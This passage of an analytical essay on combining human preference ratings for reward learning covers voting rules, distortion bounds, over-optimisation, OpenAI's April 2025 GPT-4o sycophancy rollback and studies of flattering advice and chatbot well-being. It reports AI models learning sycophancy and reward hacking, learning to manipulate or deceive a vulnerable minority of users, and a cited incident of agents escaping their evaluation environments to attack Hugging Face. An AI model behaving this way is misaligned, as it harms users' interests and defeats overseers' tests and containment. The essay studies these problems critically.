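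Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026) prove in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* that a reward model that can distinguish more answers loses less information but can run into more of these cycles. In their tests on preferences about jokes, sushi and chatbot replies, a reward model of intermediate detail often had the lowest total error.

### Strong and weak preferences

Suppose 75 people value answer X at 1 and answer Y at 0, while 25 people value Y at 10 and X at 0. If everyone picks the answer they value more, X wins 75 to 25, and a reward model trained on the pooled choices scores X 1.10 higher. But Y has the higher average value, at 2.5 compared with 0.75 for X. The choices would be the same whether the 25 people valued Y at 1 or at 1,000.

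Siththaranjan and colleagues give a more realistic case. An imaginary company uses its customers' ratings to train a chatbot that advises American school pupils on applying to college. Most customers are well off and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, which helps students from poorer families, so the chatbot learns to leave it out. This saves most users a little time but may leave others unable to afford college.

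An answer's average utility is the average of what it is worth to each person. To get its Borda count, we first replace each person's utility with a percentile, the share of answers that the person likes less, and then average the percentiles. A poor student's percentile for the grant advice can't go above 100, however much the advice is worth to them.

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that average utility and the Borda count rank answers the same way if hidden context only adds the same kind of random noise to every answer, under mild conditions on the noise. This supports the random-utility defence of ratings, as long as people differ only by chance. The result does not apply when a whole group has a stake in one particular answer.

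People with weak preferences choose less consistently, so the pooled shares contain some information about strength of preference, but it may not be enough. If everyone in the first example follows the Bradley–Terry formula, the 75 people choose X only 73 per cent of the time, while the other 25 almost always choose Y. X's share falls from 75 to about 55 per cent, but X still wins.

It isn't obvious that a developer should want average utility, though. To average utilities, someone has to decide that one person's 10 is worth ten times another's 1, and ordinary ratings can't establish that. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that serving the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous. If a rating system gave stronger preferences more weight, people would also have a reason to exaggerate. Elections ignore intensity too, and many people think that is fair.

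The Borda count also gives people a reason to misreport their preferences. Suppose the 60 per cent who prefer A pretend to rank C above B. B then gets only 0.8 wins, C gets 1.0, and A comes first with 1.2. Paid raters rarely know enough about the other ratings to do this, and may not care which answer wins, but an organised group of end users might do it.

### How much weight does a strong preference get?

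Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2025), in *The Sign Estimator*, describe what pooling does to people's tastes themselves. They assume that each person values an answer by adding up its features, such as length and warmth, and that v is the person's list of weights on those features. They also assume that the differences in features between the answers raters compare follow a bell curve centred on zero. The reward model then learns weights proportional to the average of

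w(v) × v,

where w(v) is the average of p(1 − p) over the pairs, and p is the person's probability of choosing the first answer in a pair. The product p(1 − p) is 0.25 for someone who might choose either answer, 0.09 for someone who is 90 per cent sure to choose one of them, and about 0.01 for someone who is 99 per cent sure. People with strong preferences therefore get smaller weights.

Aouad and colleagues conclude that people with extremely strong preferences have no influence at all in the limit, but their formula doesn't imply this. The small weight w(v) multiplies v, which is large for the same people. With a single feature whose differences have a standard deviation of 1, the formula gives:

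| Strength of preference | w(v) | Influence, w(v) × strength |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.207 | 0.21 |
| 10 | 0.039 | 0.39 |
| 100 | 0.004 | 0.40 |

Someone who cares 100 times as much as another person gets about twice as much influence, whereas an average of utilities would give them 100 times as much. Influence levels off at 0.40, so the method comes close to counting each firm opinion as one vote.

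Their proposed replacement, the sign estimator, chooses scores that put the winner ahead in as many comparisons as possible, regardless of the size of the gaps. They prove that it ranks answers by average utility if people's tastes are spread symmetrically around the average, because the majority then prefers the answer with the higher average utility in every pair.

Aouad and colleagues tested the sign estimator on simulated people modelled on real ones, without requiring their preferences to be spread symmetrically. It disagreed with the population's average preferences on 8 per cent of comparisons, while the usual method disagreed on 12 per cent. That is a worthwhile gain for a small change to the training code. But preferences aren't spread symmetrically among the 75 people who mildly prefer X and the 25 who badly want Y, so the sign estimator would choose X as well.

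### The worst case

*Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) quantifies how much average utility users could lose in this way. Its measure, *distortion*, is the worst-case ratio of the best achievable average utility to the average utility that a method delivers. A distortion of 1 means no loss, while a distortion of 4 means that users might get only a quarter of the best achievable average utility.

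Gölz and colleagues assume that every utility lies between 0 and 1, and that each person follows their own Bradley–Terry formula with reliability β. At β = 5, someone comparing an answer worth 1 to them with an answer worth 0 picks the better one 99.3 per cent of the time. The researchers also consider the usual limit on how far training may move the language model from its starting point. For large β, their bounds are roughly as follows:

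| Method | Distortion without the limit | Distortion with the limit |
|---|---|---|
| RLHF or DPO | At least β, and at most a multiple of β² | At least exponential in β, or unbounded |
| Nash learning | β/2 | β/2 |
| Any method, given one comparison per person | At least β/2 | At least β/2 |

Nash learning from human feedback looks for a model whose answers do as well as possible in head-to-head comparisons against the strongest rival, without using a single score. No method that uses one comparison per person can have a better guarantee. RLHF does much worse under the limit because the sizes of the gaps between scores now matter as well as the order of the scores. Its distortion is exponential or unbounded, depending on how the developer samples the pairs.

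The last row of the table comes from an exact formula, (β/2)(1 + e^(−β))/(1 − e^(−β)). At β = 5 it gives 2.53, so no method can guarantee users more than about 40 per cent of the best average utility. As β approaches zero and choices become almost random, the formula approaches 1. Almost random choices are better evidence than reliable ones because a small difference in utility changes the probability of choosing an answer by a proportional amount, so enough choices reveal the average difference. A decisive person chooses the better answer nearly every time, whether it is somewhat better or far better.

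Asking each person more questions doesn't lower the β/2 bound for RLHF or Nash learning, because neither method uses the fact that several ratings came from the same person.

These bounds assume a single prompt and unlimited data, and they describe the least favourable population, so they don't measure how much real users lose. A method with a better bound doesn't always give a better result. In the example with 75 and 25 people, β = 10 when utilities are rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. Without the limit, both RLHF and Nash learning choose X, which gives less than a third of the average utility of Y.

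### Groups that binary comparisons can't reveal

If raters fall into groups that want different things, a developer can't identify those groups from one comparison per person, even with infinitely many raters.

Suppose two populations compare answers A, B and C in pairs. In the first, everyone is indifferent and chooses at random. In the second, half the people firmly rank them A–B–C and the other half C–B–A. Every comparison comes out 50–50 in both populations. Any answer will do for the first population, but in the second the developer faces a conflict and could either offer B as a compromise or give each group its favourite.

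If each person picks their favourite of the three, each answer gets a third of the choices in the first population, while in the second A and C get half each and B gets none. Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2024), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, prove more generally that when people's preferences depend on a weighted sum of an answer's features, one choice among three answers per person can identify the mix of preferences, which one choice between two can't.

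Two comparisons from the same person can help in a similar way. In the divided population, anyone who chooses A over B will also choose B over C, whereas in the indifferent population the two choices are unrelated. Halpern and colleagues report that two comparisons per person are enough under fairly mild conditions, and that the time people take to answer may reveal how strongly they feel. All of this requires the developer to record which ratings came from the same person, as PRISM does.

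Recording who gave each rating has limits too. Shirali and colleagues found that two ratings from each person allow an approximate correction to DPO that moves it towards average utility. An exact correction of this kind exists if every type of rater judges every pair, but they prove that it can use only the pairs on which all the types agree. A developer who wants to use all the data must train separate reward models first.

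### Does pooling hide acceptable answers in Malaysia?

Malaysians asked when their country became independent might say 1957, when Malaya did, or 1963, when Malaya joined with Sabah, Sarawak and Singapore to form Malaysia. Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) use this example in *Hidden Consensus* to argue that pooling ratings keeps one acceptable answer and hides the others.

Chua and colleagues recruited Malaysians from several ethnic groups and regions, and obtained usable ratings from 20 people. The 107 prompts came from topics in Malaysian online discussions, such as religion, language and work. Three AI models each answered every prompt, and three participants marked each answer as acceptable or not. Participants could accept any number of the answers, including none. On 85 of the prompts (79 per cent), at least two answers were acceptable to two or more of the three raters. The researchers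 conclude that choosing a single winner would have discarded an answer with majority support on most prompts.

The 79 per cent figure is much less informative than it looks, because the participants accepted most of what they read. They marked 625 of 963 answers acceptable, a rate of 64.9 per cent. Suppose they had accepted answers at that rate completely at random. The chance that at least two of three raters accept a given answer would be

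3 × 0.649² × 0.351 + 0.649³ ≈ 0.717,

and the chance that this happens for at least two of the three answers would be

3 × 0.717² × 0.283 + 0.717³ ≈ 0.80.

Random acceptance would therefore produce about 86 such prompts, and the study found 85. Under the stricter test, in which all three raters accept at least two answers, random acceptance would produce about 20 prompts, and the study found 23.

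The participants wrote a reason for each judgment, and some of the reasons show a coherent alternative view, which suggests they weren't answering at random. On the use of Malay in a private company, for instance, majorities accepted both an answer that gave practical advice and one that discussed national identity. But the percentage doesn't show whether people accepted several answers because Malaysians see the subject in different ways or because all three answers were decent. A better test would be whether people with similar backgrounds tend to accept the same answers, but with 20 participants and three raters per prompt, the study is too small for that.

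Choosing one winner for each prompt also made the first answer look dominant in the study, with 57 wins against 36 and 14, although participants accepted the second answer more often overall. But 44 prompts had no outright winner, and the paper doesn't say how ties were broken. Favouring whichever answer came first would produce this sort of pattern.

Chua and colleagues didn't train a reward model, and training a language model with one doesn't necessarily eliminate a slightly less popular answer. As before, τ determines how often the language model gives that answer. If 60 of 100 raters prefer the first of two acceptable answers, and the language model starts out equally likely to give either, after training it gives the second 40 per cent of the time at τ = 1 but less than 2 per cent of the time at τ = 0.1. Halpern and colleagues call this loss of variety "preference collapse".

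The study makes a good case for letting raters accept more than one answer. This would help developers tell a close second from an answer raters found unacceptable, at little extra cost.

### Four ways to repair the pooling

Researchers have proposed many changes to how developers combine ratings. Each of the main proposals helps with a different problem and assumes a different view of whose preferences should count.

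| Repair | What it buys | Value judgment |
|---|---|---|
| Distributional rewards, used cautiously | A warning when raters or criteria conflict | Avoiding what some people dislike matters more than giving others what they love |
| Worst-group objectives | Protection for groups that would lose a vote | The worst-off group matters most, whatever its size |
| Nash learning | An answer, or a mix of answers, that no rival beats on average | Majorities should win, however weak their preferences |
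| Personalisation | Fewer people have to accept someone else's choice | The user's own preferences should decide |

Siththaranjan and colleagues train distributional reward models, which give each answer a range of possible scores. They tested them on an Anthropic dataset in which raters judged half the comparisons by helpfulness and half by harmlessness, but they left out of the training data which criterion applied. In one version, differences between the answers accounted for 53 per cent of the variation in scores, compared with 89 per cent when the researchers used only the helpfulness ratings and 77 per cent with only the harmlessness ratings. The lower figure for the combined ratings shows that the method can detect a conflict that nobody has labelled.

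The researchers then tested the reward models on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a model into giving a harmful answer. An ordinary reward model scored the harmful answer above the safe one on 25 per cent of them. Their best version reduced this to 13 per cent by judging each answer near the bottom of its range of scores, and it was only 2 percentage points worse at predicting which answers people found helpful. Without this adjustment, the same version preferred the harmful answer on 32 per cent. The researchers tested reward models from 2023, not chatbots trained on them.

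Caution is sensible when the disagreement is about harm, but it could hurt the students who need the Pell Grant. Suppose that out of 100 users, 80 value the advice at −1 and the rest value it at 20. The average is 3.2, so including the advice is better on average than leaving it out. But if the reward model represents these values as a bell curve, the bottom 1 per cent of the curve lies below about −16, and a cautious developer would drop the advice. No user values it below −1, and the curve is wide only because some users benefit so much.

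**Worst-group objectives.** A developer could instead choose the answer that is best for whichever group does worst. The simplest version picks the answer with the highest minimum score across groups, but a group's comparisons only reveal the differences between its own scores. Suppose one group scores X at 4 and Y at 1, and another scores X at 0 and Y at 2. The lowest score is 0 for X and 1 for Y, so Y wins. Adding 10 to both of the second group's scores fits its choices equally well, but the lowest score is then 4 for X and 1 for Y, so X wins.

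Shirali and colleagues prove that, among rules that use only each group's score for the answer in question, only weighted sums such as the average avoid this problem. Chidambaram and colleagues instead compare each group's score with the score of that group's favourite answer. They call the shortfall *regret* and try to minimise the largest regret of any group. Choosing X gives the second group a regret of 2, and choosing Y gives the first group a regret of 3, so their rule selects X whatever constant we add.

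This version is better, but it still assumes that the groups' scores are in comparable units. It also lets a group with 1 per cent of users outweigh everyone else if its regret is slightly larger. Someone also has to decide how many groups there are, because dividing people more finely can create a new worst-off group.

When raters prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, each by two to one, Nash learning produces all three answers equally often. An ordinary reward model gives them equal scores, so the language model keeps whatever mixture of the three it had before training. When one answer beats every rival, as A does in the 60–40 example, Nash learning with no limit on how far training can move the model always gives that answer, even though 40 per cent of people like it least. Nash learning suits someone who believes in majority rule and thinks the Borda count gives too much influence to irrelevant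 alternatives, but it is a poor choice for someone worried about minorities with a lot at stake.

**Personalisation.** Chidambaram and colleagues also offer a way to avoid a single target. Their method starts with several copies of a model and estimates how likely each rater is to belong with each copy. It then retrains every copy, giving more weight to the raters who probably belong with it, and repeats both steps. A developer can match users with the copy that suits them if there is a way to tell which one that is.

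Personalisation is attractive for matters of taste. If one person likes long summaries and another likes short ones, they don't need a voting rule. Halpern and colleagues point out that personalisation can also limit the information people see and reinforce what they already think, and they cite calls to restrict it. It also does little for other people whom an answer affects, as with the advice about coffee.

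A developer can also train several reward models that together reproduce the population's disagreements. The chatbot could then use a different one each time, or show several answers together. For the question about Malaysian independence, a simpler solution is to give both dates in one answer and explain what happened in each year.

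## What training on approval does to users' interests

A perfectly fair way of combining ratings would still measure only what people approve of, and people sometimes approve of answers that are bad for them. Someone who has quarrelled with a friend may prefer the chatbot that takes their side, even if apologising would do them more good. If approval and benefit usually go together, training on approval should still help most users most of the time, but it also makes the exceptions more common, because it pushes the model towards whatever scores highest, including answers that score higher than they deserve.

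### How a small error grows

Suppose a reward model correctly scores 99 of every 100 answers a chatbot writes. Ninety of these are ordinary answers, worth 5 to the user and scored 5. Nine are excellent answers, worth 8 and scored 8. The remaining answer flatters the user, and the reward model scores it 10 although it is worth only 2. The developer uses best-of-n sampling, in which the chatbot writes n answers to each question and the user sees the one with the highest score.

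| Answers to choose from (n) | Average score of the chosen answer | Average benefit to the user |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.3 | 5.2 |
| 10 | 7.1 | 6.4 |
| 100 | 9.3 | 4.2 |
| 500 | 10.0 | 2.0 |

When the reward model chooses from ten answers, the user benefits, because it usually picks an excellent one. Among 100 answers, there is a 63 per cent chance that at least one is flattering, and the reward model always picks a flattering answer if there is one. The chosen answer's score keeps rising as the number of answers grows, but with 100 the user ends up worse off than with no selection.

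Reinforcement learning has a similar effect. With the penalty described earlier, it raises the share of flattering answers from 1 per cent to 35 per cent when τ = 1, and to 86 per cent when τ = 0.5.

Researchers call this *over-optimisation*. In 2022 Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured it by using a large reward model in place of people and training smaller reward models on its judgments. As they optimised answers harder against a small model, the scores it gave kept rising, while the large model's scores for the same answers rose at first and then fell.

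The problem is still open. *Can You Trust Your Preference Models?* (Formenti, Agrawal and Garg, 2026) points out that training amplifies a reward model's errors instead of averaging over them. Automatic scores can have the same weakness. The paper cites a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI agents pursuing a high score in an internal evaluation escaped their isolated environments and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

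They propose finding the reward model's errors before training exploits them. They train several preference models on the same ratings and treat disagreement among them as a warning. One language model writes an answer, and a second reads it and writes a rival answer that makes the preference models disagree as much as possible. People could then judge these pairs. In small experiments with an artificial judge in place of people, this search found more pairs on which the preference models got a clear preference backwards.

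Formenti and colleagues acknowledge that preference models can agree with one another and still be wrong, which is likely if the raters themselves enjoy flattery. Collecting more ratings helps a reward model predict what raters would say, but it doesn't help when raters misjudge what is good for users, because a model that predicts raters better also learns their weaknesses better.

### What ratings reward besides quality

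The best-known weakness of approval ratings is that people tend to favor longer answers, and this inflated their approval of the Reddit summaries described earlier. Voters on a public leaderboard such as Chatbot Arena may also be impressed by headings, bold type and bullet points, or by the way an answer appears on screen.

Leaderboard operators can adjust for features like these by adding them to the Bradley–Terry formula. For length, it becomes

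P(A beats B) = σ(s_A − s_B + γ(ℓ_A − ℓ_B)),

where s is a model's score and ℓ is the length of its answer. The votes determine γ along with the scores. If γ is 0.4 for every 100 words, an answer that is 100 words longer than an equally good rival wins about 60 per cent of the votes, and the scores no longer include that advantage. Chatbot Arena's operators introduced an adjustment for length and formatting in 2024. It is harder to adjust for a confident tone or for agreement with the user, which software can't simply count.

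Leaderboards also encourage developers to select models for their ability to win votes. *The Leaderboard Illusion*, a 2025 study by Singh and colleagues, identified 27 private versions that Meta tested on Chatbot Arena before it released Llama 4. Testing many versions and publicising the winner is best-of-n sampling applied to whole models. If all 27 were equally good and each score had a standard error of 10 points, the top version would score about 20 points above average by chance. Collecting more votes reduces the effect of chance, but it doesn't remove the advantage of a version that wins votes through charm.

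Training on ratings can also make mistakes harder to catch. Researchers have found that evaluators can approve a model's wrong answers more often after RLHF, so some of the model's gain in approval may come from errors evaluators missed.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-documented case of a product going wrong in this way is OpenAI's update to GPT-4o. OpenAI began releasing it on Thursday 24 April 2025, finished the next day, and knew by Sunday that something was wrong. According to OpenAI, the model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The company changed the model's standing instructions late on Sunday night and started restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours.

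The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial on their own, including fresher data, better use of memory and user feedback, and a new reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together these changes weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. It thinks the ratings probably amplified the shift towards sycophancy, because users sometimes favour agreeable answers.

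OpenAI called this an early assessment. Neither of its two accounts describes an experiment that removed only the thumbs signal, so nobody outside the company can tell how much of the sycophancy the signal caused. Memory may also have contributed, since OpenAI had seen it make sycophancy worse in some cases.

OpenAI's automatic evaluations generally looked good before the release, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no deployment test for sycophancy that could have backed up their impression, and it released the model because the users had reacted well. The user test was unlikely to catch sycophancy, because it measured whether people liked the model, and a sycophantic model has learned to please them.

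In its first account, OpenAI wrote that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would now give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. In its second, it promised to test for sycophancy before releases and to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a launch even when user tests looked good. It also admitted that it had not paid enough attention to how many people were using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice.

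User feedback also helped to expose the problem, since OpenAI was monitoring it that weekend, and the company withdrew the update within days. The episode is a better argument against training on immediate clicks than against listening to users. People who complain about a chatbot can describe how it behaved over several conversations, while a thumbs up covers one answer and gives no reason.

### Advice that takes the user's side

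OpenAI's accounts don't measure how sycophantic advice affected the people who received it. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) studies this using quarrels between people.

Researchers first measured how often 11 language models side with users. On the Reddit forum r/AmITheAsshole, people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. The researchers took 2,000 posts whose top comment blamed the poster, and found that the models cleared the poster 51 per cent of the time on average. A coin toss would clear about half of these posters, so this figure alone doesn't show that the models lean towards users. Showing that would also require measuring how often the models blame posters whom the forum cleared.

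The evidence from 3,027 general requests for advice is better. Human advisers endorsed what the person had done 39 per cent of the time, and the models' average rate was 47 per cent higher (apparently meaning percentage points). These rates exclude answers that took no explicit position, which made up about 70 per cent of the typical model's answers. But when the researchers included those answers and classified them in different ways, the models still endorsed users more often than the human advisers did.

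Cheng and colleagues then ran two experiments. In the first, 804 people imagined themselves in one of four quarrels from Reddit and read an AI answer that said they were in the right or in the wrong. In the second, 800 people spent eight rounds discussing a real conflict of their own with one of two versions of GPT-4o. The researchers instructed one version to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" and the other to treat them as the opposite.

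The table gives the estimated effect of the sycophantic version compared with the critical one, on scales from 1 to 7.

| | Imagined quarrel | Participant's own quarrel |
|---|---|---|
| Belief that they were in the right | +2.07 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.34 | −0.49 |
| Rating of the answer's quality | +0.64 | +0.46 |
| Likelihood of using the model again | +0.83 | +0.61 |

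Participants gave higher ratings to the advice that left them less willing to apologise or make amends. They called the two versions objective or fair about equally often, so many of them don't seem to have noticed the flattery. The sycophantic version also mentioned the other person less and gave less consideration to their perspective. That person had a stake in the advice but couldn't rate it.

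A rough calculation shows how much training on such ratings could favour sycophancy. In the second experiment, the confidence interval for quality implies a standard deviation of about 1.4. If the ratings follow a bell curve, a random rating of the sycophantic version will be higher than a random rating of the critical one about 59 per cent of the time, which is a Bradley–Terry gap of about 0.37. Training on this seemingly small gap at τ = 0.1 would multiply the odds of the sycophantic answer by about 40. This isn't a forecast for any product, because real training includes other signals, some of which discourage sycophancy.

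The experiments had no neutral version, so some of the difference could have arisen because the critical version talked people into apologies they didn't owe. In the imagined quarrels, participants took the place of someone the forum's top comment had blamed. But nobody independent judged who was at fault in the real quarrels, and the researchers had deliberately asked about ambiguous situations. A participant who had done nothing wrong was not harmed by being less willing to apologise.

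Cheng and colleagues measured intentions right after the conversation, so the experiments don't show whether anyone later behaved differently towards the other person. In the version that *Science* published in 2026, they report three experiments with 2,405 participants in all, and again conclude that even one conversation with a sycophantic model reduces people's willingness to take responsibility. The evidence that people rate flattering advice more highly is strong enough to worry anyone who trains models on ratings, but whether that advice harms them depends on what they would otherwise have done and whether that would have been right.

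### When only a few users are easy to manipulate

An average can also hide serious harm to a small group. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams and Carroll (2024) trained language models with reinforcement learning on feedback from simulated users. The models reliably learned to manipulate or deceive users when this earned better feedback. Even when only 2 per cent of users were vulnerable to these tactics, the models learned to identify those users and manipulate or deceive them, while behaving appropriately with everyone else.

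It may seem surprising that 2 per cent of users can have this effect. Suppose that honest answers get a rating of 7 from everybody, while manipulative ones get 9 from vulnerable users and 2 from the rest. A model that treated everyone alike would have no reason to manipulate, since its average rating would fall from 7 to 0.02 × 9 + 0.98 × 2 = 2.14. But if it can recognise the vulnerable users, it can manipulate them alone and average

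0.02 × 9 + 0.98 × 7 = 7.04.

Manipulating 2 per cent of users raises average approval only slightly, but training still favours it because approval among the other 98 per cent doesn't fall. A developer who tested this model on a random sample of users would find that average approval had risen slightly and that most of the sampled conversations looked fine.

Williams and Carroll found that two possible remedies, further safety training and AI judges that filter out bad answers during training, helped in some settings and backfired in others. Their users were simulated, though, and the researchers built in the vulnerability that the models exploited. The study is good evidence that training on user feedback can produce targeted manipulation, but it provides little evidence about how many real people would respond like the vulnerable simulated users, or how easily a model could identify them.

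### What happened in trials lasting weeks

Trials that follow real people for longer have produced less alarming results. For *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (2025), Fang, Liu and colleagues at MIT and OpenAI asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or a more emotionally engaging voice, and to personal, impersonal or open-ended conversations. They measured loneliness, contact with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and compulsive use.

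*Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025) gives the team's preregistered research questions, which were whether the voice and the type of conversation affected these outcomes. In the updated report, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use*, the researchers detected no significant effects of the assigned conditions.

The first version of the report described several effects, including less loneliness and dependence among people who used voice. But those estimates adjusted for how long people spent with the chatbot, which depended partly on whether they used voice or text. People who talk for six minutes a day by text may differ from people who talk for six minutes by voice, so the adjustment loses some of the protection against bias that random assignment provides.

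People who used the chatbot for longer ended the month lonelier and more dependent on it, and spent less time with others. The researchers didn't assign how long each person used it, so the extra use may have made people lonelier, or lonelier people may have chosen to use it more.

This trial is good evidence against the claim that an engaging chatbot harms the average user within a month. People given the engaging voice talked for 6.2 minutes a day, compared with 4.4 for text, and the team detected no harm on any of its four measures. But the trial doesn't contradict Cheng and colleagues, because every group used GPT-4o, none went without a chatbot, and the researchers didn't vary how readily the model agreed with people. Five minutes a day is also far less than heavy users spend.

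*A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) compared people who spent at least ten minutes a day with a companion chatbot for three weeks with people who played word games instead. The groups did not differ significantly in loneliness, social health or relationships. The chatbot users reported a stronger desire to connect socially after one and two weeks. The chatbot may have encouraged them to seek company, or it may have left their need for company unmet.

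*We Need Large Language Models Optimized For Our Well-Being* (Anderson, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 study by Luettgau and colleagues in which people readily followed personal advice from AI models but their well-being didn't improve. This result counts against the assumption that the advice people accept helps them, though it doesn't show that the advice harmed them.

### Would better signals fix the fault?

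Defenders of ratings can reply that a thumbs up is a poor signal and that developers should collect better ones. The GPT-4o episode partly supports this reply, because OpenAI's primary reward signal had limited sycophancy until the update weakened it. InstructGPT also became more truthful through training on paid raters' judgments. Developers could instruct raters to mark down unjustified agreement, or ask users to rate advice again after acting on it.

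Late ratings are harder to train on. Suppose a user says after a month that a chatbot's help with a difficult relationship was useless. The chatbot may have given 200 answers in that time, and the rating doesn't show which of them caused the poor result. Anderson and colleagues call this a credit-assignment problem and give the example of a user who keeps asking for reassurance about someone's ambiguous romantic signals. The answer that the other person is "probably just busy" is comforting and may be reasonable each time, but weeks of such answers can delay an honest look at the situation.

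They suggest three ways to train models for users' longer-term interests. The least demanding is to score single answers for qualities that psychologists connect with well-being, such as helping a person consider someone else's perspective. The most demanding is to wait for the outcomes and compare whole conversations. As an intermediate option, developers could train a model to predict how a conversation will turn out and use its predictions to reward each answer.

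To see how the middle option works, let Vₜ be the predicted outcome after answer t. Each answer earns the change in the prediction, Vₜ − Vₜ₋₁. Over a whole conversation of T answers, these changes add up to

(V₁ − V₀) + (V₂ − V₁) + … + (V_T − V_T₋₁) = V_T − V₀.

If a reassuring answer leaves the predicted result at 6, it gets no reward, however much the user liked it. A question that helps the user see the situation clearly might raise the prediction to 7 and get a reward of 1. This method spreads the reward for a distant result over many answers, but, as Anderson and colleagues note, someone still has to specify which result to aim for.

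The predictor is also imperfect. If developers use it instead of checking what happened to people, training will favour conversations whose results the predictor overrates, just as the reward model in the first example overrated flattery. Replacing thumbs ratings with long-term satisfaction is also risky, because a system can satisfy people by changing what they want. Better signals should reduce the gap between approval and benefit, but developers would have to keep checking them against real outcomes for as long as they trained on them.

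### Who decides what counts as well-being?

Anderson and colleagues accept immediate preference as a reasonable target for summarising, coding and looking things up. For personal advice, they want AI companies to offer at least one widely accessible, optional mode trained and evaluated for long-term well-being. Users would pick a role for the assistant: a "concierge" does what they ask, a "collaborator" thinks the problem through with them, and a "coach" challenges them.

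They define well-being broadly, as how much an interaction supports a person's functioning and life outcomes over a longer period. It could include less regret, more accurate beliefs, progress towards goals and better relationships. They also recommend established questionnaires such as the Satisfaction with Life Scale.

A critic can object that this list involves many unstated moral choices. For example, a woman deciding whether to give up a promising job to look after her father might serve her goals by staying, but improve her relationship with him by leaving. A company training an AI coach must decide how much each outcome counts, either directly or through its choice of questionnaire. Many users would reasonably prefer an assistant that does what they ask to one that works towards a company's idea of a good life.

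Some of the measures could also reward the behaviour they are meant to prevent. A chatbot could reduce people's regret by convincing them that all their past decisions were right, so someone who never apologised to a friend might not regret it. Life-satisfaction questionnaires are harder to influence with a single flattering answer, but they still measure how much a person approves of their life as a whole.

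To address the charge of paternalism, Anderson and colleagues propose letting users choose the mode, overrule the assistant and leave at any time. When the assistant disagrees, it would briefly explain why, using the user's own goals or the evidence. The company would also publish what each mode is trained to achieve. Anderson and colleagues concede that defaults and labels can still steer people.

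These safeguards deal well with the worry that an assistant will pressure people, but less well with the question of who defines well-being, because a user who chooses a coach hasn't chosen the measure of well-being used to train it. Using goals that people state before they ask for advice would leave less for the company to decide. But those goals can be unwise or unfair to others. Anderson and colleagues would add limits to protect other people, though someone has to set those limits too. Training on approval also involves these choices, because it treats what the user likes now as what matters and leaves out everyone else.

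### Outcome data that would settle the dispute

Li, Jiang and Liu (2026), in *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks*, argue that finding no unacceptable answer in a sample doesn't show that a system is safe for sustained use. They want researchers to name a specific bad outcome and test whether AI use contributes to it, and they don't assume that sustained use is harmful. They also warn that averages can hide harm to one group, and that a careless search through many groups will produce false alarms.

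Developers already run much of the necessary experiment when they test an update on a small number of users, as OpenAI did. In such a test, a developer could ask volunteers for permission to follow them for several months, then randomly assign them to three versions of one model that differ only in one reward signal. The first version would be trained without any signal from users, the second would learn from thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings given immediately, and the third would learn from ratings given after users had acted on the advice.

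Before asking for advice about a decision, each volunteer would write down what they would count as a good result. Researchers would later find out what the volunteer did and how it turned out, and check facts such as whether a bill was paid or a course completed. After a quarrel, they would also ask the other person, with both people's consent, whether amends were due and whether the volunteer had made them. To study a vulnerable 2 per cent, researchers would need about 20,000 volunteers per copy to include 400 such people, and they would have to define vulnerability before seeing the results.

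If the copy trained on thumbs ratings won the most approval but led to worse results by the volunteers' own standards, the critics would be right that training on approval works against users' interests. If approval and results improved together, including among vulnerable users, the defenders could fairly call the GPT-4o update a mistake in how one company combined its training signals. The third copy would test the proposed remedy. If the remedy works, this copy should produce better results than the second, even if its users enjoy the conversations less, and the people those users had quarrelled with should notice the difference.
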